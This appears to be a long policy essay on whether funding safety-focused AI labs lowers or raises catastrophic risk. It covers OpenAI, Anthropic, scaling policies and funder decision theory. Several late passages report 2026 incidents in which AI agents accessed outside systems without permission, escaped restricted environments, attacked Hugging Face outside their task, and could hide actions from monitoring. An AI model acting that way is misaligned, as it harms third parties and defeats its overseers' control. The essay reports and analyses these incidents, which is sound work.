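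Google and DeepMind both continued their work, and there is no sign that OpenAI's founding slowed either of them for long. Musk wanted OpenAI to feel "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months. He put the chance that DeepMind would succeed within two or three years at probably more than 10 per cent, and said it was better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, overestimating them is dangerous because a leader who believes a rival is close gives up precautions.

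Musk left OpenAI a few years later. He had hoped it would be a counterweight to Google (Fortune, 2023), but came to think it had failed him. He then started xAI, another AGI developer.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In March 2017, when OpenAI was just over a year old, Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why it was giving the lab $30 million over three years. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy instead offered general support, which the lab could spend on anything.

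Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of its funding to come from a partnership with OpenAI, and little from what the money would buy. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, jointly oversee its safety and governance work, and visit about once a week. He planned to encourage research on alignment, meaning ways to make an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, with much more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

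Open Philanthropy publicly justified the grant as a way to influence OpenAI, which already existed. It did not claim that the money would keep a riskier lab from starting, and it didn't discuss whether the money might make dangerous AI arrive sooner. It said it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding because the lab had other large sources. OpenAI says that as a nonprofit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024). The grant would be roughly a fifth of that total.

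Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's personal ties to OpenAI. He shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were also Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties would help him learn what was happening inside OpenAI, but they also made it harder for an outsider to trust his judgement of the people there.

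Critics objected to the grant almost at once. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if OpenAI didn't particularly need the money, it must be getting something else, most obviously an endorsement from people known for worrying about AI. An endorsement can affect the race more than money does, because it helps a lab recruit people who would otherwise have had doubts.

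After reviewing some of the correspondence and talking to Karnofsky, Moskovitz said he saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He thinks it would most likely have raised money and set up its for-profit company sooner than it did in 2019, or its original donors would have given more. He doubts that the grant sped up AI and hopes that taking part slowed it down. He isn't neutral, but he is surely right about the founding, which came before the grant.

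His critics mostly had a smaller effect in mind. A lab with less money runs fewer experiments, and one of the experiments it couldn't run might have been the success that attracted the next investor. One critic compared the research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1 per cent chance each time of a spectacular result. On those odds, a lab with only $30 million has a 26 per cent chance of at least one such result. For a lab that already has $105 million, another $30 million raises the chance from about 65 to 74 per cent. For a lab that can draw on the full $1 billion that OpenAI's donors had pledged, another $30 million makes almost no difference.

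Moskovitz rejected the comparison. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and had seen investors put in money based on a good story and modest milestones. If OpenAI's investors would have been as easy to satisfy, a shortage of money in 2019 would have lowered its valuation and had little other effect.

The money may also matter less than the people. One defender of the grant guessed that staff who joined OpenAI out of concern for the long-term future had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He thought the cash had a tiny effect by comparison, and that most of those people would have worked there without the grant. If he is right, Hoffman's worry about endorsement matters more than the argument about OpenAI's finances.

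Outsiders have little evidence of what the board seat achieved. According to one secondhand account, an Open Philanthropy researcher believed it had led to good changes but couldn't describe them because of a confidentiality agreement.

Karnofsky has offered something closer to a displacement argument. Years later, when asked about the complaint that OpenAI had sped up AI, he agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare. But he guessed that without OpenAI, some other company would be doing similar things and would care less about the risks. He didn't name the company, and it is hard to think of one in 2015 that had the researchers and donors and was waiting for an opening. Google comes closest, but OpenAI did not keep Google from doing anything.

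### Anthropic

Seven OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to start a competing lab, Anthropic, in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. They left partly because of differences over safety. Anthropic has argued publicly that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

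Altman had reasoned in much the same way about Google six years earlier. Like his email, Anthropic's argument is a case for adding a lab to the field rather than replacing a riskier one, so it depends on some further benefit from having a careful lab near the front. That lab might build AGI first, do safety research that requires the most advanced models, or show governments and competitors that precautions are practical.

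OpenAI did not visibly slow down when Anthropic's founders left, and it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic has said that it had already trained a first version of its own assistant, Claude, in spring 2022, and used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how much demand there was. The delay is some evidence of restraint, and makes it hard to blame Anthropic for starting the commercial race.

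The founders' most likely alternative was to stay at OpenAI. They might also have gone to Google. Tallinn believes they might instead have raised the money for a company from ordinary venture capitalists. He thinks they preferred investors like him because they did not want the profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy.

OpenAI lost some of its most safety-minded people when they left to found a new lab. In a hypothetical case with no other developers, the original lab starts with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Its most careful staff leave, which raises its risk to 25 per cent, and they found a lab with a risk of 10 per cent. If each lab is equally likely to finish first, first-arrival risk falls from 20 to 17.5 per cent, but cumulative risk rises to 32.5 per cent. If the split instead raises the original lab's risk to 30 per cent, first-arrival risk stays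 at 20 per cent, so the split brings no benefit even by that measure.

The founders might have had little influence at OpenAI, in which case OpenAI lost less when they left. They were senior people there and decided it was better to leave, which suggests they thought their influence was small.

Anthropic soon needed far more money than safety-minded investors could provide. The Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) lists Tallinn's $124 million round in May 2021, $580 million in April 2022, when the company had about 40 staff, and $65 billion in May 2026. Amazon committed up to $4 billion in September 2023 and the same again in November 2024. Some of Amazon's money may have displaced another project, because without Anthropic, Amazon would probably have spent more on its own models or backed someone else's. Nobody outside Amazon knows how much more it would have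 spent, or how good those models would have been.

Money given to a safety-minded lab can also reach its competitors. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, the successor to Musk's xAI, up to $120.5 billion for computing power in a deal that runs into 2029. The payments will be about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. The deal may hold SpaceXAI back for a while, because it can't train its own models on chips that Anthropic is using, but it also gives SpaceXAI money to build more. A funder who backed Anthropic to weaken less careful developers would have to weigh these payments against any staff and customers Anthropic has taken from them.

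Anthropic (2026) filed for a public share offering on 26 October, and describes its work as AI research and products that "put safety at the frontier". The company says in its prospectus that its purpose is to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, but warns investors that it can't promise to achieve this (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks the filing shows that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. He also thinks its central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, which the company says it must do or lose to its rivals. If he is right, Anthropic moves as fast as its competitors, and in Gan's model it would put as much competitive pressure on them as a careless lab would.

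### Did these labs start the race?

Critics cite these three histories to argue that the people who feared a race to AGI did a great deal to create it. Musk's alarm about DeepMind led to the founding of OpenAI. OpenAI trained the people who founded Anthropic, and Musk's quarrel with OpenAI led to xAI. In 2017, Open Philanthropy looked for companies that were explicitly working towards transformative AI, were at the front of research and employed top people. It thought that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, and both had raised money from people who worried about AGI. The only other candidate it mentioned was Vicarious, which had Moskovitz on its board.

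Defenders of founding these labs argue that the large technology companies would otherwise have built much the same systems with less care. Those companies were already spending heavily before OpenAI existed. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and the pay offers that Brockman recorded support his view. Google researchers also invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its competitors, and published it in 2017.

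It is much less clear that the large companies would have been less careful. Google announced a conversational AI called LaMDA in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT, but did not release it to the public. It may have held back out of caution, worry about its reputation or fear for its search business. After ChatGPT came out, Google rushed to release its own chatbot, and in April 2023 it announced that it was merging Google Brain with DeepMind. Altman had proposed OpenAI so that someone other than Google would build AGI first, but OpenAI seems to have made Google move faster.

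The dates are therefore better evidence that these labs sped up the race than that they created it. Large companies were investing in AI research before any of these labs except DeepMind could have provoked them, so powerful language models would probably have come anyway. The rush to release them came after OpenAI's success. Even so, speeding up the race by a year could cancel the benefit of adding a safer project that might arrive first, as it did in the running example.

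Internal documents from the rivals would be better evidence than dates, because a company can increase its spending just after a competitor's success for reasons of its own. Budget papers from Google in 2015 and 2016, or from Facebook, might show whether OpenAI was a reason to hire faster. One internal email from Microsoft became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. In it, Microsoft's chief technology officer told its chief executive in June 2019 that he was very worried about how far ahead Google was in AI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the next month. Fear of Google was therefore pushing Microsoft to compete in AI regardless of OpenAI, but investing in OpenAI was a much quicker way to do so than building a comparable team from nothing.

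DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have affected the field differently, judging by where their people would otherwise have worked. DeepMind's founders would probably have been academics, so their company added to the field. Most of OpenAI's early researchers would have been at Google, DeepMind or Facebook, so OpenAI moved people who were already building AI to a lab whose leaders had a stated commitment to safety. Anthropic's founders would probably have stayed at OpenAI, which lost their caution when they left and continued without them. Records of the job offers these people turned down, and evidence of how quickly their old employers replaced them, would make these conclusions firmer.

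None of the projects that the founders named as threats stopped because of a safer rival. If the safety-minded labs displaced anything, it was companies that never formed, perhaps because their would-be founders joined DeepMind or Anthropic instead. This may have happened, but a funder has no particular reason to assume it happened often enough to reach the 26 per cent break-even chance.

### What a count of AGI projects can show

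The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small think tank, conducted the first survey of AGI projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) reported 45 projects in 30 countries. Three years later, the institute found 72 projects in 37 countries, an apparent increase of more than half in the number of projects.

Most of that increase came from better searching. GCRI's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* added sources such as the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and used suggestions from readers. Its recount for 2017 found at least 70 projects. Of those, 57 were still active in 2020 and 13 were not. Another 15 had started since 2017, so the field had grown by two projects.

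| Year counted | Survey | Projects found | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 45 | 30 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 70 | 36 |
| 2020 | 2020 | 72 | 37 |

The number of AGI projects can grow even while safety-minded labs keep some others out, because cheaper computing and a few famous successes can bring in new ones. Testing for displacement requires comparing the field with what it would have been without those labs, rather than with what it was before. Perhaps 20 new projects would have started between 2017 and 2020 without safety-minded labs, and those labs prevented five of them. Or perhaps only ten would have started, and excitement about OpenAI and DeepMind inspired five more. GCRI would have counted 72 projects either way.

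A project that never started also leaves almost no evidence for a survey to find. GCRI relied on public information and treats even its count of existing projects as a minimum. A researcher looking for displaced projects would have to find founders who tried to raise money and gave up, then ask them why.

A count of projects also doesn't reflect their size. The largest project in the 2020 survey had more than 100 times as many people as the smallest. If ten tiny projects close and one large one opens, the count falls by nine, but the chance that somebody builds AGI may rise.

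Far fewer companies today can afford to develop the most advanced models. The United States has about five (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI), and China has several more. The total depends on how close to the best models a developer must be to count. Of the five American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic are labs described here, Google owns another, DeepMind, and SpaceXAI grew out of a business started by an OpenAI co-founder.

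Few companies can compete at this level because it costs so much. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to thezvi's account of its filing. If investors will support only about five such companies, Anthropic may now be taking the place of another developer. That was not true of DeepMind in 2010, when a few million dollars was enough to start a lab. But the number of companies could grow, because an investor who sees a lab go from $124 million to a valuation of $965 billion in five years has a good reason to fund a sixth.

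## Whether the safer project stays safer, and what it passes on

The first funders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were judging small teams of researchers. But the risk depends on how careful those organisations are when one of them builds an AGI, which may be many years after the first funding.

In the running example, the funder puts the safer project's risk at 10 per cent and needs a 26 per cent chance of displacement to break even on cumulative risk. If the team's standards later slip and the project's risk rises to 20 per cent, the break-even chance rises to 58 per cent.

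Suppose the true chance of displacement is 40 per cent. If the team stays as careful as it was, the grant lowers cumulative risk from 55.2 to 52.8 per cent. If the team drifts, the grant raises it to 58 per cent, even though the funder estimated the chance of displacement correctly. A funder who thinks the team is as likely to drift as not can use the average of the project's two possible risks, 15 per cent, which puts the break-even chance of displacement at 41 per cent.

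The riskier project can change too. If regulators or customers would have pushed its risk down from 30 to 20 per cent, while the safer project stayed at 10, the funder would need a 44 per cent chance of displacing the riskier project.

### What wears the margin away

A careful team that does well will soon need billions of dollars for computing power. Few people give away that much money, so the team has to sell something. Once it has customers and competitors, a three-month safety test can cost it three months of sales.

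The safer project will also need investors who care less about safety than the first ones did. Tallinn's $124 million round was less than a thousandth of what Anthropic had raised by June 2026. An early funder can ask for voting rights or a legal structure that protects the company's mission, but later investors can make their money conditional on changing that structure.

The staff change as well. People who join a team of ten because it is careful differ from most people who join a company of thousands, and the most worried may leave in protest, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Anthropic has had protests too, and in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits the public resignation of one employee, Jacob Coxon, with making worries about AI safety mainstream. If the race models are right, a close rival puts pressure on a team even when its staff and investors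 stay the same.

The first estimate of how careful a project will be is also likely to be too favourable, because a funder who picks the most careful-looking of several applicants will sometimes pick the one that is best at looking careful. The funder also needs to know how careful the project will be *if it succeeds*. A project that never raises much money may keep all its principles and never build an AGI. The growth that makes success possible also makes it harder to stay careful.

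Growth can also help a project stay safer, because a rich company can pay for safety work that a small team couldn't afford and has more to lose from a scandal. So its safety advantage over rivals need not shrink as it grows. The companies' record on this is mixed.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework published by any company for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each one required. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

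In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the pledge always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people nevertheless took the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

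Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge. The policy still includes promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready for a more dangerous model | Pause | No general promise to pause |
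| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches or exceeds them |
| A careless competitor is level or ahead | May lower its own safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons, whatever others do. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it calls public targets and not hard commitments. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

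Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, those others would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic (2026) added three practical reasons when it announced the change. Tests often can't show whether a model has passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the highest standards. According to RAND, one of those standards, keeping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, is "currently not possible" for anyone. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also told Business Insider it had changed the policy because of "heightened competition" and weak regulation.

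Much the same reasoning leads a funder to back a safer project. If someone will build AGI anyway, stopping alone achieves little. But a funder pays for a careful project mainly because careless ones may be close behind, and that is the one situation in which Anthropic no longer promises to wait. Its promises are firmest when it is far ahead or its rivals are also careful, and in both cases the rivals are less of a threat.

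It is harder to say how much this raised the risk. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and Williams and Freund had never thought it likely to pause. They came to prefer that the company say honestly what it would do, rather than keep a pledge it might have argued its way out of. If they are right, the safety margin was always smaller than the pledge suggested, and the change in February mostly made this known to outsiders. But they also think a company that has dropped such a pledge is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the pledge would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and admitting to high risk in a report while defending the release will not have the same effect.

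There is also evidence of restraint. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model to only a handful of trusted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic gave up some sales, although a company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same.

### OpenAI's structure and its pauses

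When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit. Two years later it set up a for-profit company, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In October 2025 it removed the cap and replaced this company with a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's board. A safety committee can stop the release of a model.

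OpenAI's legal form shows how much of the original arrangement can change within ten years, though not how likely OpenAI is to cause a catastrophe. A donor who relied in 2017 on the absence of shareholders could do so for only two years.

OpenAI's treatment of its safety staff is more direct evidence. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Within a year, both its leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic.

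In 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) from several labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, accessed outside computer systems without permission. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after one such escape. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* put the pause at a little over two weeks.

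OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had checked the repairs.

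These pauses show that a leading lab can stop without waiting for its rivals. They are weaker evidence that it would stop for long. Both came after failures that embarrassed OpenAI, and even a company that cared only about profit would want to fix a system that was attacking other organisations. An 11-day pause also sets a lab back far less than the year or two that safety research might need.

### What outside graders found

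The best-known comparison of labs' safety practices is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies. According to NDTV, they used public information and what the companies told them, and gave marks in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

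Anthropic got the highest safety grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+, while xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek got an F (민 (2026), *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun). The evaluators also found that the four highest-graded companies had weakened earlier safety commitments, which they called "moving the goalposts" (WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026)).

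The ranking is some evidence that a lab founded over safety worries stays more careful than others. But nobody has shown how to convert a grade into a probability of catastrophe. Some categories also reward companies for disclosing information, and NDTV reports that xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, so a low grade may partly reflect a lack of disclosure. Mistral said the index didn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, was also an early investor in the top-ranked company, though the seven experts did the grading.

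Existential safety is the category closest to the funder's concern, and the report found all nine companies failing in it and called their efforts "entirely inadequate". The index therefore offers very little evidence that one company is safer than another in the area where a funder most needs it. The overall grade also seems insensitive to the promises a company makes. Anthropic received the same C+ in July 2025, when its pledge to pause was still in force. Its new risk reports may have made up for the lost pledge, or the graders may never have given the pledge much weight.

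The grades suggest that it matters which rival a safer project displaces. Suppose a C+ meant a 10 per cent risk, a C 11 per cent and an F 30 per cent. To break even on risk, a funder backing the C+ lab would need a 90 per cent chance of displacing the C lab, but only a 26 per cent chance of displacing the F lab. In practice, though, a safety-minded lab seems more likely to draw staff from another safety-minded lab, as Anthropic did from OpenAI.

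### Safety ideas that rivals copied

A safer project can lower cumulative risk without displacing anyone if it makes other developers more careful. In the running example, adding it to the field leaves cumulative risk unchanged if its research, lobbying and the example it sets cut every other project's risk by about 12 per cent. If the safer project's own risk rises to 20 per cent, it has to cut the others' by about 25 per cent to keep cumulative risk unchanged.

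The strongest case for such an effect is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months of its own, and that some companies also copied its filters that block questions about biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with frameworks, and say these served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz criticizes the new version of Anthropic's policy but also credits Anthropic with getting the two rivals to write frameworks.

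It is less clear whether companies would have adopted such frameworks without Anthropic's example. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments got sixteen companies to promise frameworks of this kind, and they might have asked for something similar anyway. A framework is also easy to write, and its value depends on what a company will give up to follow it. The index found that the leading companies were becoming less willing to make such sacrifices.

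Anthropic's example may now be lowering the industry's standards instead of raising them. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding anything like its risk reports. The Future of Life Institute has the same worry about all the companies that loosened their commitments.

### The test of September 2026

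*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published by Anthropic's chief executive on 12 September 2026, was an unusually public test of the lab's influence. It called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, although the attack had nothing to do with their assigned task. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

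He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

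The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised evaluators the same kind of access. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the direction was correct. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. None of these replies committed a company to a limit on how fast it would improve its models.

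Others distrusted the motive. David Sacks, a technology investor and frequent critic of Amodei, said that companies worried about superintelligence could simply agree not to build it. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, compared the proposed coordination to a cartel. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that competition makes the danger worse but doubted that companies should police themselves. Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping, China's leader, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

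The companies' later actions are better evidence than their statements. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the access fell short of Altman's promise. METR's first assessment of how OpenAI's models misbehave covers only one large training run. Another group, Apollo Research, can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

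So within about two months, OpenAI adopted a weaker version of part of the one step that Anthropic took itself, though Anthropic may not have been the cause. Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, and OpenAI had already paused some training in August. OpenAI presented its agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the same accord alongside Anthropic's own commitment.

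Still, Amodei's position at the front of the field seems to have helped him get a quick answer that an outsider probably would not have got. When the 2023 letter called for a pause, the labs carried on. Three years later Amodei asked for something milder, and Altman, his main competitor, agreed within hours. The attack on Hugging Face explains some of the difference, but Altman was also replying to a company that was setting a standard he could be measured against.

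### Methods, people and investors' confidence

The same labs have also passed on ways of building more powerful AI. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, published a method for training an AI on people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. They wanted a way to teach AI goals that are hard to write down. The method also made language models better behaved and much easier to sell. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT a helpful assistant, and other developers adopted it too.

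That example shows why a funder can't simply count published safety research as a benefit. A technique that makes AI do what its user wants also makes the AI worth more, which draws in money and speeds up the race. Other research from these labs was not also meant to improve safety. In 2020 a group at OpenAI that included Amodei showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, which gave any company with enough money a reason to build a bigger model.

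People who leave a lab take its methods with them. Arthur Mensch worked at DeepMind before he co-founded Mistral in 2023, and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last of nine companies for safety. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, which may be more careful than OpenAI. A funder can't choose which kind of founder a lab will train. If the safer project has a one in five chance of producing an extra competitor as dangerous as the riskier newcomer, the chance of displacement needed to break even rises from 26 to 42 per cent.

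One lab's success also makes the next lab easier to fund. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had about ten employees and no product. Investors were paying for Sutskever's record, and they had also watched OpenAI and Anthropic grow from small research groups into very large companies. Anthropic and xAI have both still been seeking large sums while their leaders support a slower pace, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed.

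### Whether the good outweighs the bad

Defenders of safer labs can reply that most of the harm would have happened anyway. Large companies had the money to discover that bigger models work better, and talented researchers would have founded start-ups whether or not they had worked at DeepMind. Fewer people worked on safety, so that work is more likely to have depended on these labs. A lab's influence also grows with its success. A team of ten could not be expected to cut everyone else's risk by 12 per cent, but a company whose policies shape laws on two continents might.

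The case against is that every developer wants methods that make its AI more capable, while the careless ones have the least interest in burdensome precautions. If the riskier project in the running example ignores the safety methods the safer one publishes, the two existing projects have to become about 22 per cent less risky, instead of 12, to keep cumulative risk unchanged when the safer project is added. They have to improve even more if the riskier project also borrows the safer one's capability methods and arrives sooner.

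The record fits the second argument somewhat better. Capability methods spread to nearly every developer. Safety frameworks also spread widely on paper, but developers weakened them when following them looked likely to become burdensome. The record is short, though, and includes no case in which better safeguards prevented a catastrophe or failed to prevent one. A safety-minded lab's influence might also matter most in a future crisis, when governments and rivals want advice and will listen to someone who builds the systems.

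Some of the benefit of a safer project may not require funding another lab. Anthropic's defenders have long argued that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, and that only a leading lab can provide it. But METR, which doesn't develop frontier models, now has people working inside Anthropic and an agreement to study OpenAI's largest training run. Funding METR's work therefore doesn't add a competitor. The more access labs give such groups, the less a funder needs to fund a new AGI project to study dangerous AI.

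## When many funders reason the same way

The calculations so far are for one funder making one grant. But anyone with enough money and the same fears can use the argument for backing a safer project, so several funders may act on it at once, each expecting to stop the same riskier project.

In the running example, cumulative risk is 55.2 per cent if the riskier newcomer joins the field and 42.4 per cent if a safer project replaces it. If a second funder then backs another careful team for the same reason, the risk rises to 48.2 per cent, because the first grant has already stopped the only riskier project and the new team displaces nothing. A third funder raises the risk to 53.3 per cent and a fourth to 58 per cent, which is higher than the 55.2 per cent if none of them had funded a project.

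All four funders could still say that a careless group was about to start, that they backed a careful team, and that the careless group then gave up. Each would claim to have lowered the risk by 12.8 points, for a total of 51.2, although together they have raised it by 2.8.

The second column of the table assumes that one grant is enough to stop the riskier project. The third assumes that each grant has a separate 40 per cent chance of stopping it. The last column shows how high that chance must be for the whole group to leave the risk at 55.2 per cent.

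| Funders who each back a safer project | Risk if one grant is enough | Risk if each grant has a 40% chance | Break-even chance for each grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4% | 52.8% | 26% |
| 2 | 48.2% | 53.8% | 33% |
| 3 | 53.3% | 56.4% | 49% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 59.6% | Not possible |

If each careful project has a 40 per cent chance of replacing the careless one, the first funder reduces the danger, the second undoes part of that reduction, and the third leaves the world in more danger than if nobody had funded anything. Four funders can't break even, even if they are certain to replace the careless project, because four careful projects are together more dangerous than one careless one.

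The result is much better if each funder aims to replace a different rival. Four safer projects that replace four riskier ones cut cumulative risk from 84.6 to 58 per cent. So a funder should ask the others which projects they expect to stop. Under first-arrival risk, additional safer projects do no harm unless they make AGI arrive sooner. If every project is equally likely to reach AGI first, the risk falls from 16.7 per cent with one safer project to 13.3 per cent with four.

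### Two ways to count a decision

Under causal decision theory, people choose the act with the best effects and take other people's choices as given unless the act would change them. A funder who follows it still has to guess what others will do. Suppose there is one other possible funder, and one grant is enough to stop the riskier project. Paying lowers the risk by 12.8 points if the other funder doesn't pay and raises it by 5.8 points if the other funder does, so it is worth paying unless the other funder is more than 69 per cent likely to pay.

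Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a way of reasoning. People who reason the same way about the same facts will reach the same answer, so each should choose the answer that turns out best when all of them act on it. Four funders who think exactly alike would therefore refuse, because the figure is 58 per cent if they all pay and 55.2 per cent if they all refuse. If there were only two or three such funders, they would pay.

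The four funders could do better if each rolled a die and paid only on a one or a two. This would bring the expected risk down to 47.9 per cent, even with a 20 per cent chance that nobody pays. They would do better still by talking to each other and choosing one of them to pay, which brings the risk down to 42.4 per cent. Funders who follow causal decision theory can also coordinate this way, because if they knew that all four were about to pay, any of them could see that dropping out would lower the risk to 53.3 per cent. They all want the same thing, so their main problem is that they don't know about each other.

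The two theories differ more when one investor's money can replace another's. Suppose no riskier project was coming and ten investors could each supply all the money a careful team needs. Each can truthfully say that the team will get its money anyway, so on the causal view, investing adds no risk. But if all ten refused for the same reason, the team would not start, and cumulative risk would stay at 36 per cent instead of rising to 42.4 per cent.

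Jaan Tallinn has conceded this point about his own investments in AI labs. He thinks his critics are usually wrong to imply that AI would not happen, or would happen much more slowly, without his money. But in an online discussion, he accepted that the criticism is fair from the viewpoint of functional decision theory. He cited a recent comment by Wei Dai, a cryptographer whose ideas helped lead to that theory, about turning down an invitation to invest in Anthropic.

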